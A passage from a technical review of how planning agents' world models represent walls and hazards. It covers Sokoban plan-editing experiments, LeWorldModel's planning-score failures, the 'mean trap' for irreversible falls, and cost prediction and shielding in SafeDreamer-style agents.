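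Both parts of the edit contributed to its success. Leaving out the "never" marks on the short route lowered success much more for walking than for pushing, so where the agent walks seems to depend heavily on which squares its plan rules out.

Edits could also prevent a mistake. In another set of 200 corridor puzzles, the agent failed every level when it had no extra time. Adding an arrow that took the agent into the corridor, or one that moved the first box aside, could make it solve some of these levels. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, the agent's arrow worked well, but the box's arrow did no better than a random vector. The agent could carry out the safe plan once the plan was in its memory, so it had the capacity to respond in these levels.

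### Harder levels and plans that lead to dead ends

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested edits on hard levels from a standard collection, using a DRC that they had trained themselves. They made the smallest change to the state $h$ that raised the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2} \max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

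where $p$ is the probe's weights for that direction. They also set the scores of the other answers to zero. Edits to a box's direction changed the move as intended in 49.3% of cases, but edits to the agent's own direction did so in only 7.1%. In Bush and colleagues' levels, walking edits had worked better. The likely reason is that the agent's own arrows matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the walking levels were built around such a stretch.

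The box edits seemed to fail when they would have caused a simple dead end, such as pushing a box against a wall when the agent would later need to move it away. If so, the network discarded the planted plan because of its consequences. To allow for this, Taufeeque and colleagues also tried all three alternative directions for each box and counted a success if any of them worked without causing such a dead end, which raised the success rate to 82.5%.

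That rise is not evidence that dead ends caused the failures, because three independent attempts, each with a 49.3% chance, would produce at least one success 87% of the time. Comparing the success rates of edits that do and don't lead to a dead end would be a better test. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the failures occurred because they edited only the box's current square, which left the old plan in the rest of the memory. When they stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better route.

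The same agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, although every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. It had apparently learned to delay moves it couldn't undo until its plan was ready.

### How a wall removes a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how this network builds its plan. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the channels hold planned routes. One, for example, has high values on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

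The network extends a route by copying high values from one square to the next, both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Where a route runs into a wall, the network writes a negative value, and the same copying carries it back along the route. A simplified version shows the effect. Let squares A, B and C lead to a wall, and at each tick replace every square's value with the average of its own value and the next square's:

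| Tick | A | B | C | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −2.5 | −3 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −1.75 | −2.75 | −3 |

After four ticks, every square on the route has a negative value. If the wall's value were +3, no square would fall below 1 and the route would remain. In the real network, different directions at the same square also suppress each other, so when one route weakens, another can replace it.

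The researchers tested this by making the negative values at a wall positive. In their main example, the plan then went through the wall. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, at moments when a planned square had lost more than half its value just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves and 48.9% in channels for imminent ones, where negative values also help to choose between routes. The negative values at a blocked square therefore affect the plan, but the test did not measure the moves that followed.

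Knowing the channels also made edits more effective. Changing the agent-movement channels directly redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits using the earlier probe. For box movements, the success rates were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also put weight on channels merely correlated with the plan. They found similar channels and copying patterns in four more Sokoban networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points.

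### From walls to hazards

These experiments show that a network trained only on reward can plan several moves ahead, and that changing the plan changes what the agent does. But most of the edits changed the agent's intended moves rather than a fact about danger. "Never" means that the agent will not step on a square, whether because of a wall, a dead end or a better route elsewhere. The evidence that obstacles shape the plan comes from the wall experiments, and it is weaker for dead ends.

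A wall is also an easy case, because it rules a route out completely. If the agent can enter a hazard but loses reward for doing so, it has to weigh that penalty against the length of the detour, and this network may not make such comparisons. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one, although every step reduces its reward. Its usual preference for short routes seems to arise because they normally join up first. A network trained on a game with penalty squares might learn to compare penalties, but nobody has shown this in a DRC.

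Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC on a small version of Pac-Man with ghosts. Their probes could partly decode which squares the agent would visit over the next 16 steps. They did not probe for the ghosts' positions or edit anything.

The largest gap concerns agents with a separately learned world model. In the DRC, the weights that extend a route also encode how a push changes a box's position, which Taufeeque and colleagues describe as part of a learned transition model. Because prediction and planning use the same numbers, a negative value at a wall can weaken a route directly. In a planner that scores rollouts, a predicted wall can change the plan only by changing a rollout's score.

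## LeWorldModel: a planning score that misses a wall and averages away a fall

Unlike the Sokoban agent, LeWorldModel has a separate planner, which scores each rollout by the distance between the predicted final state and the goal. When a researcher replaced this score and left the world model unchanged, success at reaching distant goals in a navigation task rose from 26% to 98%. A later study added hazards from which the agent cannot recover, such as thin ice. In that study the score was only part of the problem, because the world model predicted the average of crossing safely and falling through.

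### How LeWorldModel predicts and plans

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained a world model on recorded images and actions, without rewards. Its encoder turns each image into a latent state $z$ of 192 numbers, and its predictor forecasts the next state from the current one and an action. The loss is

$$\lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda S$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. With this term alone, a model could predict perfectly by giving every image the same state, which would make the states useless. The second term, $S$, prevents this by pushing the states toward a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in all directions. Nothing in the loss concerns goals or the distance between places.

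As with V-JEPA 2, the planner receives an image of the goal and uses CEM to look for the action sequence with the lowest score

$$C = \lVert \hat{z}_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{z}_H$ is the predicted state at the end of the rollout and $z_g$ is the encoded goal image. In the studies described here, a plan usually covers 25 steps of the simulated environment.

The latent state contains much physical information. In Push-T, the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, a linear probe's estimates of the block's position had a correlation of 0.99 with its true position. LeWorldModel planned better in this task than two comparable world models. But it did worse than both in TwoRoom, the simplest of the four test tasks, in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door. Maes and colleagues suspected that the term $S$ caused the poor result, because it spreads the states over 192 directions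 although only the dot's two coordinates vary.

### A score that flattens and then reverses

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) traces the TwoRoom failures to the planning score. A reproduction of LeWorldModel reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Its predictions were good enough for the task. The planner looks 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

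The latent state also contained the dot's position. A linear probe recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.9922 on positions outside the probe's training set. But the distance between two latent states was a poor guide to the distance between the places they represented:

| True distance (arena units) | Mean latent distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
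| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

The latent distance barely changes once the dot is more than about 80 units from the goal, and it falls beyond about 120. The planner can therefore improve its score by moving a distant dot even farther away. In 26 of the 37 failures with goals 100 steps away, the dot finished farther from the goal than it had started.

Singh then compared pairs of places that were equally far apart, some in the same room and some on opposite sides of the wall. The score was on average 4% lower for pairs on opposite sides, although the only path between them goes through the door. The difference was 13% for pairs 20 to 40 units apart and had disappeared at 80 to 100 units.

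You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, offer a geometric explanation. They propose that the latent states lie near a curved surface, while the score measures straight lines through the space around it. Suppose the states form a ring of radius 1, with a small gap that the agent cannot cross. The squared straight-line distance between two states separated by an angle $\theta$ is

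$$2 - 2\cos\theta$$

The score is 2 a quarter of the way round, 4 at halfway, and 2 again at three quarters. The state at three quarters gets the same score as the state at one quarter, although the agent has to travel three times as far to reach it.

The term $S$ may also contribute. If it spread the states with a variance of 1 in each of the 192 directions, two unrelated states would typically be $\sqrt{2 \times 192} \approx 19.6$ apart, close to the plateau in the table. This is probably not the whole explanation, because two of the four models Singh measured had no such plateau.

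### Changing only the score

Singh tried two replacements for the score. The first uses the probe to read the dot's position from the predicted and goal states, then measures the distance between the two positions. The second is a small network that estimates how many steps separate two states. It was trained on pairs of frames from recorded episodes, without position information. Singh kept the encoder, the predictor and the search the same, and tested each score on the same 50 episodes at each distance.

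| Score | Charge for crossing the wall, relative to an equal distance within a room | Goals reached, 25 steps away | Goals reached, 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 0.96 | 94% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 1.00 | 92% | 88% |
| Estimated number of steps | 1.24 | 98% | 98% |

This is stronger evidence than a probe can give about whether the planner uses the state. All three planners used the same frozen world model, so the difference in success must come from the score. The latent state contained the dot's position, and the planner could respond to it once a score took it into account, but under the original score the position influenced the plan too little.

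The wall's effect on this result is less certain. Most of the gain, from 26% to 88%, came from a score that treats the wall as empty space, so the flattening with distance caused most of the failures. The step estimate added another five successful episodes out of 50. Singh attributes this to its higher penalty for crossing the wall, but a difference of that size could be chance. Because TwoRoom's wall and door never move, the network could also learn from the recorded episodes which positions are many steps apart, even if the latent state contained nothing about the wall.

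The study covers one environment and one training run per model. The learned step estimate also did much worse with the weights that Maes and colleagues had released. With those weights, the planner reached 14% of the distant goals using the original score, 70% using the decoded positions, and 34% using the step estimate. The step network had first learned from states computed from real images, but a planner has to score predicted states. The network's error rose by 74% on the released model's predictions, compared with 3% on the reproduction's. Training it on predicted states as well cut the 74% increase to 11%, and the planner's 34% success rate already includes this correction. A learned penalty for a hazard could fail in the same way if its designers trained it only on real observations.

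In Singh's study, the model with the smallest one-step error reached 26% of the distant goals, while the released model, with more than three times the error, reached 14%. This contradicts Singh's claim that, across the four models, more accurate prediction went with worse planning over long distances. Models whose latent distances ranked the real distances more accurately succeeded more often, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

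### Other tests with walls

The result for long distances holds up in a larger test. You and colleagues used 300 pairs of start and goal at each distance, and in TwoRoom the two were always in different rooms. Their replacement score needs no training:

1. Encode 5,000 frames from recorded episodes.
2. Link two of these states if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and give the link the length of the straight line between them.
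3. Calculate the shortest path along the links between every pair of states.
4. Score a predicted state by the length of its path to the goal.

Each link is short, so a path has to follow the curved surface. Success rose from 27% to 95% for TwoRoom goals 75 steps away. For goals 100 steps away, it rose from 81% to 100% in Reacher (a two-jointed arm task), from 35% to 51% in a cube-moving task, and from 13% to 28% in Push-T.

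Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) give clearer evidence about the wall in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*. They used a different world model, built on the I-JEPA image encoder, in a similar two-room task called DotWall. They trained a small network to adjust the states before the planner compared them, so that later frames in the agent's own successful runs counted as closer to the goal. Overall success rose from 54% to 98%. It rose from 21 to 25 of 25 cases when start and goal were in the same room, and from 4 to 22 of 23 when the wall blocked the straight path.

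They also tested both scores on layouts where the wall and the door were in places not used to adjust the score. When comparing two positions in these layouts, the original score correctly ranked the one with the shorter route to the goal 71.9% of the time, and the adjusted score did so 85.8% of the time. Memorising a layout cannot fully explain the adjusted score's result, so the encoded image probably contains some usable information about where the wall is.

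Other researchers have reached a similar diagnosis. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) finds that the directions that matter for a task may contribute too little to the total latent distance. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) describes retraining LeWorldModel so that its latent distances reflect what the agent can reach in limited time. Retraining improved results in four of five comparisons, but it changed the model's latent states as well as the planning score.

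A wall is an obstacle rather than a danger, because the dot loses only time by running into it. Changing only the score would still test whether an agent can respond to a hazard, but the learned scores may not transfer to hazards, because they reflect a wall only through the extra steps needed to get past it.

### Search failures and favourable errors

A planner can also fail because its search never finds a good plan. *IMWM* (Gao, Han et al., 2026) replaced LeWorldModel's predictor with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was exact, but kept the latent-distance score and the size of the search. Success fell slightly in TwoRoom, from 87.7% to 85.5%, and rose in the cube task, from 66.2% to 76.8%. In 86 of the 87 TwoRoom failures and 127 of the 139 cube failures, none of the plans the search tried would have reached the goal. *IMWM* concludes that the search was the bottleneck.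 Starting the search from a similar recorded demonstration, with the learned predictor and the same score, raised success to 98.2% in TwoRoom and 88.3% in the cube task.

You and colleagues blame the score instead. They crossed the two scores with the learned predictor and the exact simulator, using 100 TwoRoom pairs at each distance:

| Goal distance | Original score, learned predictor | Original score, exact simulator | Path score, learned predictor | Path score, exact simulator |
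|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 92% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 steps | 65% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 75 steps | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |

Exact predictions did not fix the failures of the original score. With the learned predictor, trying four times as many plans raised the original score's success rate by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of the four tasks.

The two findings are compatible, because a misleading score steers CEM's sampling away from the goal. Gao and colleagues kept the misleading score, which may be why their samples contained no good plans. A good starting plan can make up for a bad score by starting the search near the goal. In TwoRoom the score seems to be the underlying fault, since *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports that most planners came close to perfect success there once they had a learned value function, even though their search methods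 differed greatly. In Push-T, by contrast, Jia and colleagues found failures in which a known solution scored better than any plan the search had recorded.

As the Metaworld results suggested, searching also favours plans that score well because of a prediction error. In a Push-T example from Pham and Bera (2026), *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, an expert's actions had a latent-distance score of 4.75. CEM found a plan with a lower score of 4.40, but its largest action was 2.32 times as large as the expert's largest. The predictor had probably seen few actions that large, so the better score may have come from an error. This is only one example, and a plan can differ from the expert's and still work.

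As a safeguard, Pham and Bera trained a decoder to estimate the physical state at the end of the plan and penalised any mismatch with the goal. Average success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%. They also changed the search method and its starting point and limited the size of the actions, so the gain cannot be attributed to the decoder alone.

The path score might have worked for the same reason, because it penalises predicted states that lie far from any recorded one. You et al. tested this with a version that kept the penalty but measured straight lines between the recorded states. This version gained at most 14 points over the original score and often did slightly worse. Prediction errors therefore explain little of the planner's difficulty in TwoRoom. They matter more in the cube task and Push-T, where exact predictions raised the path score's success by 7 to 24 points.

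### The average of crossing and falling

LeWorldModel makes a more predictable error when the same action can have different outcomes. Training on squared error leads it to predict the mean of those outcomes, just as such training would lead MuZero's decoder to draw a ghost at half strength in each of the two places it could be. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) calls the result the mean trap.

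Suppose that a latent state is a single number and the goal is at 1. An agent that crosses a patch of ice ends at 1 with probability 0.7 and falls through, ending at −1, with probability 0.3. The model predicts

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

and the planner gives this prediction a score of $(0.4 - 1)^2 = 0.36$. The average score of the real outcomes is

$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times (-1 - 1)^2 = 1.2$$

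A safe detour gets the agent to 0.3 by the end of the plan.

| Route | Score of the predicted state | Average score of the real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Detour | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The planner takes the ice. For any random outcome $x$ and goal $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-g)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[x]-g\big)^2 + \text{Var}(x)$$

and the planner calculates only the first part. In the example, the variance that it leaves out is 0.84, more than twice the score it assigns to the ice.

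Chowdhury and colleagues prove that neither a better score nor a larger search can fix this problem for a planner that receives only the mean prediction. Their proof compares two worlds in which the direct route to the goal takes 10 units of time if the agent doesn't fall, a detour takes 20 and the episode lasts 50. In the first world the direct route is safe. In the second, an agent on the direct route falls through the ice half the time and stays there until the episode ends, so the route takes 30 units on average. The proof has the safe route in the first world pass through a state exactly halfway between "crossed" and "fallen", which makes the mean prediction the same in both worlds. The planner therefore chooses the same route in both. If it chooses the direct route, it takes 10 units longer than necessary on average in the second world, and if it chooses the detour, it takes 10 units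 longer than necessary in the first.

The failure shown in the proof may be less likely in real environments, because the halfway state may be unlike anything in the recorded data, and a learned score could then rate it badly.

The researchers also measured the effect in LeWorldModel by training a linear probe to recognise a fallen agent or object and applying it to moments just before a real fall. The probe clearly detected the fall in the state that the encoder computed from the next real image, but not in the model's prediction of that state. The latent state can therefore represent a fall, but the planner relies on a prediction that omits it.

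### Planning over several futures

To address this, Chowdhury and colleagues built a planner called Contingent Latent Planning, or CoLaP, which leaves LeWorldModel frozen and adds three parts.

The first is a sampler that adds a random shift to each prediction. It learned the sizes and directions of these shifts from LeWorldModel's errors in 5,000 episodes outside its training data. The planner draws eight futures for each plan, and some of the futures that cross the ice include a fall.

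A planner can predict the fall and still choose to cross if the score barely penalizes falling. Suppose the fallen agent in the earlier example ended at 0.8 instead of −1, because an image of an agent under the ice looks much like the goal image. The average score of crossing would be $0.3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.012$, and even a planner with the exact probabilities would cross.

The second part therefore replaces latent distance with $d(z, z')$, an estimate of the time needed to get from one state to another. The estimate has to differ by direction, since falling takes one unit of time and climbing out is impossible. If it were the same both ways, the time from the fallen state to the goal could be no more than the time back to the ice plus the time from there:

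$$d(\text{fallen}, g) \le d(\text{fallen}, \text{ice}) + d(\text{ice}, g) \le 1 + d(\text{ice}, g)$$

A fall would then add at most one unit. Training raises $d$ between random pairs of frames but limits it to about 1 between consecutive ones. No recorded episode shows a fallen agent getting out, so nothing keeps $d$ low from a fallen state to a recovered one. The planner learns without labels which outcomes are irreversible, but it may also treat an outcome as irreversible when recovery is possible but missing from the data.

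The third part lets a plan continue in two ways, depending on what the agent observes. As in Murphy's example of the two places, this makes it useful for the agent to look before committing to a course of action.

The researchers tested the planner on nine tasks with random events. In the tasks with a hazard, a typical crossing fails half the time. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal, as a percentage of 200 episodes.

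| Task | LeWorldModel's own planner | One prediction, scored by time to goal | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin ice in one room | 75.0 | 77.5 | 99.5 |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 39.0 | 57.5 | 83.5 |
| Arm that breaks on a narrow patch | 60.5 | 67.5 | 92.0 |
| Arm that breaks on a wide patch | 57.0 | 69.0 | 90.5 |
| Pit for the pusher | 46.0 | 36.0 | 50.5 |
| Pit for the block | 37.5 | 14.5 | 13.5 |
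| Hole for a carried cube | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| One of two doors locked at random | 0.0 | 60.5 | 71.0 |
| Random pushes, no hazard | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 45.4 | 53.6 | 66.8 |

In the first four tasks, the sampler and the time estimate raised average success far more together than separately. With neither, and no branching, average success was 55.4%. Sampling alone raised it to 61.9% and the time estimate alone to 67.9%, but the two together raised it to 88.9%. Replacing the time estimate with one that was the same in both directions lowered it to 61.1%. Branching added only 2.5 points, since there is nothing useful to observe before a fall through the ice. The researchers also let the single-prediction planner try at least 20 times as many plans, which raised its average success over four tasks by about 2 points.

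CoLaP did badly on tasks the planner could not reliably do even without the danger. With the hole switched off, the single-prediction planner still never got the cube to its goal, because the latent state hardly changes when the cube moves. With the pit for the block switched off, it succeeded in only 19.5% of episodes. To steer the block around the pit, the pusher must first move away from its position in the goal image, and the planner rarely completes such a route within its short horizon. LeWorldModel's own planner did better on this task by pushing the block straight across, despite the risk of it falling in.

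The successes also depended on favourable data. Every hazard was visible in every frame, and the recorded episodes contained many accidents. In the two arm tasks, the arm broke in 15.5% and 21.6% of episodes. The researchers also used the simulator's record of positions to find the moments of risk, which made up half of the sampler's training examples. Designers who did not know where the hazard was could not do this.

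A fall raises CoLaP's score because it stops the agent from arriving. If a hot floor damaged the agent without slowing it down, the estimated time to the goal would not change, and the planner would choose the hot floor whenever it was the shorter route. Avoiding that kind of damage requires predicting it separately, as SafeDreamer does.

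## SafeDreamer: giving predicted harm a place in the planner's score

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost prediction to DreamerV3, so that the agent predicts harm separately from reward. The predicted cost affects the agent's choices by design, but the published experiments give only indirect evidence on whether that prediction depends on where the hazard is.

### A price for predicted harm

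During training, the environment reports a cost at every step, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A new network, $C$, learns to predict the cost $c_t$ from the latent state $s_t$, and its error joins DreamerV3's training loss:

$$L_{\text{SafeDreamer}} = L_{\text{DreamerV3}} - \ln C(c_t \mid s_t)$$

This error also adjusts the encoder, so training favours keeping a hazard in the latent state even if the hazard doesn't affect reward. A second critic estimates the long-run cost of each state.

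The agent should earn as much reward $J^R$ as possible while keeping its expected cost $J^C$ within a limit $b$. A standard method turns the limit into a price, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J^R(\pi) - \lambda \big( J^C(\pi) - b \big)$$

Suppose one route has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 7 and no cost. The first scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 0.75, and the second scores higher when $\lambda$ is above 0.75.

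In the version that plans at decision time, the multiplier depends on the real cost $J_k$ of the latest episode:

$$\lambda = \max(0,\; 0.1P + 0.01I + 0.01D)$$

Here $P = J_k - b$ is the excess over the limit, $D$ is any increase in $J_k$ since the previous episode, and $I$ is the running total of those increases. With a limit of 2, if $J_k$ increases for the first time, from 2.2 to 2.5, then $\lambda = 0.05 + 0.003 + 0.003 = 0.056$. If the next episode has no cost, $\lambda$ returns to zero.

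### One planning step

The planner uses CEM, as PlaNet does, but checks costs before it picks the best sequences. In each of six rounds, it draws 500 sequences of 15 actions and ranks them as follows:

1. Predict the reward and the cost at every step of each sequence.
2. Scale the predicted cost up to a whole episode by dividing its sum by 15 and multiplying by the episode's length.
3. If enough sequences fall below the limit, discard the others and rank the remaining ones by predicted reward, or by reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. If too few do, rank all 500 by lowest cost.

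The filter in step 3 is strict. With a limit of 2 and an episode of 1,000 steps, the predicted costs of a sequence must add up to less than about 0.03, and a single predicted collision adds 1. The multiplier is much weaker because Huang and colleagues cap it at 0.1, so a unit of cost cancels at most a tenth of a unit of reward. For image tasks, they set the limit above zero because the network predicts a small positive cost even in safe states, so every plan would fail a limit of zero.

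Another version trains an actor in imagination, as Dreamer does, but on costs as well as rewards. The multiplier on cost rises whenever the imagined cost exceeds the limit, and a further penalty grows with the square of the excess.

### Results in 2023 and since

Safety-Gymnasium is a set of simulated tasks where robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding marked areas, fragile vases and moving obstacles. Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with DreamerV3, with model-free methods that limit cost, such as CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and with safety methods that learn a model, such as LAMBDA and Safe SLAC. In five image-based tasks, the actor version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% lower cost. In a racing task, DreamerV3 earned a reward of 32.2 with a cost of 56.4, while SafeDreamer earned 25.3 with a cost of 0.43.

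The SafeDreamer paper also tests a planner that had the exact simulator but no critic. This planner had trouble avoiding moving obstacles, which the paper attributes to its lack of cost estimates beyond 15 steps. It also drew only 150 samples, so a weaker search may have contributed.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) later ran SafeDreamer on sensor readings instead of images in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*. They also ran their own agent, SPOWL, and TD-MPC2, which ignores cost. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

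| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier goal task | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 |
| Point robot, harder goal task | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
| Car | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| Four-legged robot | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 |

A robot that stays where it starts also incurs no cost, so where SafeDreamer's reward is low, its zero cost is weak evidence of safe planning. Latyshev and colleagues point out that cost estimates are too high early in training, so any strict fixed limit rules out the exploration that would correct them. SPOWL instead accepts a plan that looks at least as safe and rewarding as the average rollout of its current policy. The comparison may favour SPOWL, because SPOWL's designers ran it and SafeDreamer's main results used image inputs.

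By late 2026, researchers were adding predictions of harm to already trained world models. In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) froze both a plan-proposing policy and a world model built on LeWorldModel, then trained a small network to predict violations from the rollouts. A proposed plan goes ahead unless this network flags it, in which case CEM searches for a similar plan that passes. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 21.5% to 2.3% in TwoRoom, from 50.0% to 8.6% in a maze task and from 84.5% to 37.8% in Reacher. *SafeDojo* (2026) goes beyond simulation, training robot policies with predicted contact probabilities and testing them on a real Franka arm.

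Deng and colleagues found that the safe plan closest to the original is often to stop. If the robot is heading straight into a wall at speed $v$, stopping changes the action by $v^2$, while moving along the wall at speed $w$ changes it by $v^2 + w^2$. They added a penalty of $(w-v)^2$ for changing speed, which makes moving along the wall at half speed the best choice.

### A shield that overrides the policy

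Approximate model-based shielding keeps a policy trained only for reward and checks its actions before they take effect. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added a cost prediction to DreamerV3 and used it as follows:

1. Start 512 rollouts with the action that the policy proposes, and let the policy continue for 15 steps in each.
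2. Use the predicted costs, and critics that estimate later costs, to judge whether each rollout breaks a safety rule within 30 steps.
3. If more than 1% of the rollouts do, take an action from a backup policy trained only to minimise cost.

The 1% is a tolerated risk of 10% minus a 9% allowance for error. The table shows the number of violations throughout training in five Atari games. In the table, "price" means DreamerV3 with a Lagrange multiplier.

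| Game | DreamerV3 | With price | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

Each figure comes from one training run. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, the rules forbid running out of oxygen, being hit, and surfacing without a rescued diver. The total combines all three, so it does not show whether the shield responded to the oxygen level.

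Overriding a policy doesn't teach it to behave differently. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) describes a robot whose policy keeps steering into a hazard while the backup policy keeps braking. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore penalised predicted cost in the policy's training as well. In one goal task, the agent with the shield and a simple penalty averaged 9,354 violations, compared with 24,996 for DreamerV3 with a Lagrange multiplier, though the shielded agent earned slightly less reward.

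### What the guarantees cover

SafeDreamer's objective limits the average cost per episode. An agent with no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 200 in the hundredth has an average of 2, which meets the limit.

The shield's guarantee concerns a probability. Goodall and Belardinelli proved that the estimated chance of staying safe is within $\epsilon$ of the true chance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of rollouts $m$ satisfies

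$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{2}{\delta}$$

and if the world model's next-state probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon/n$ in every state, where $n$ is the number of steps ahead. With their settings of 512 rollouts and $\epsilon = 0.09$, $\delta$ is about 0.25, so the theorem guarantees a single check only 75% of the time. Over 30 steps, the model's error must not exceed 0.003. They call this assumption strong and suggest that it may be needed only in states relevant to safety. But a trained agent avoids many of those states, and its model may be least accurate there, as MuZero's was for unlikely actions.

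*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes their more recent shield, which checks whether the backup policy could still keep the agent safe after the proposed action. It divides the permitted risk over the episode, so a 5% limit over 1,000 steps allows 0.005% per step. If the dynamics are known, the safety guarantee holds from the start of training. The version built on DreamerV3 has a guarantee only if its world model is correctly calibrated.

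### Does the predicted cost depend on the hazard?

Let $s_1$ be a predicted state with the hazard and $s_0$ the same state without it. The hazard changes the score of that step by

$$\big[R(s_1) - R(s_0)\big] - \lambda \big[C(s_1) - C(s_0)\big]$$

where $R$ is the predicted reward. If the predicted cost is the same in both states, no multiplier, however large, will make the agent avoid the hazard. The cost network could achieve a fairly low error by responding to something that often accompanies harm, such as high speed.

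A direct test would edit the latent state to move the hazard, then record the predicted cost and the chosen action. Random edits of the same size would serve as a control. If the action changed, the experimenter would plan again with the edited rollouts but the original costs. If the planner then returned to its original action, that would show that the hazard had affected the choice through the cost prediction. Huang and colleagues did not report such an edit.

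SafeDreamer's ablations bear on the question indirectly. Without the image-reconstruction loss, the agent's cost did not fall, and a larger latent state reduced cost further. Both results are consistent with the cost network needing scene details that reconstruction preserves. But the agent without reconstruction also gained reward more slowly, so its latent state may have been worse overall.

Latyshev and colleagues found the opposite with SPOWL: adding a decoder reduced reward without improving safety. The inputs probably explain the difference. SPOWL receives distance readings directly, whereas an agent that sees only images has to find the hazards in them. When SafeDreamer receives sensor readings, it calculates the cost from the reconstructed readings instead of using the cost network, so the hazard's position directly affects the score if the reconstruction is accurate.

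Deng and colleagues' maze task suggests that a latent state can lack the detail needed for safe control. For mazes not seen in training, they used a probe to read the robot's predicted position from the rollout, then looked up that position on an obstacle map computed from the current image. Adding the map made control safer by supplying the obstacles' positions, so the rollout didn't have to preserve them.

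*WAtcher* (2026) reports a related test that retrained a safety monitor for robot arms with imagined futures from different sources. In one comparison, the monitor's balanced accuracy was 81.0% when the robot policy's own video model imagined the result of the proposed action and 78.4% when a separate world model did. In the other, the figures were 77.4% and 75.0%. The source of the imagined future therefore affects how well the monitor detects danger, but these scores don't measure changes in the robot's actions.

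The cost labels can also omit a danger. In *VLM-SAFE*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a stopped school bus with children crossing, where a driver should brake long before any collision produces a cost. They had a vision-language model rate the safety of recorded driving scenes and trained a world model to predict the ratings.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

Many cautious planners use disagreement between several predictors trained on the same data as a warning that the world model may be unreliable. The disagreement is meant to indicate epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a lack of data. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that, in the type of recurrent world model used in PlaNet, Dreamer and SafeDreamer, this disagreement can shrink during a rollout while the errors grow.

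They trained agents on four simulated movement tasks, five times each, with five extra networks to predict the next latent state. From each run they picked the ten starting states where these networks disagreed least and the ten where they disagreed most. They then generated 50-step rollouts, executed the same actions in the simulator, and compared the body positions in the two.

The prediction errors grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low for familiar starts, while for unfamiliar ones it began high but soon fell to the same level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, meaning that the predicted states tend to move toward regions that the training data cover well. The predicted rewards were also higher than those the simulator gave, probably because a trained agent's familiar states are mostly successful ones.

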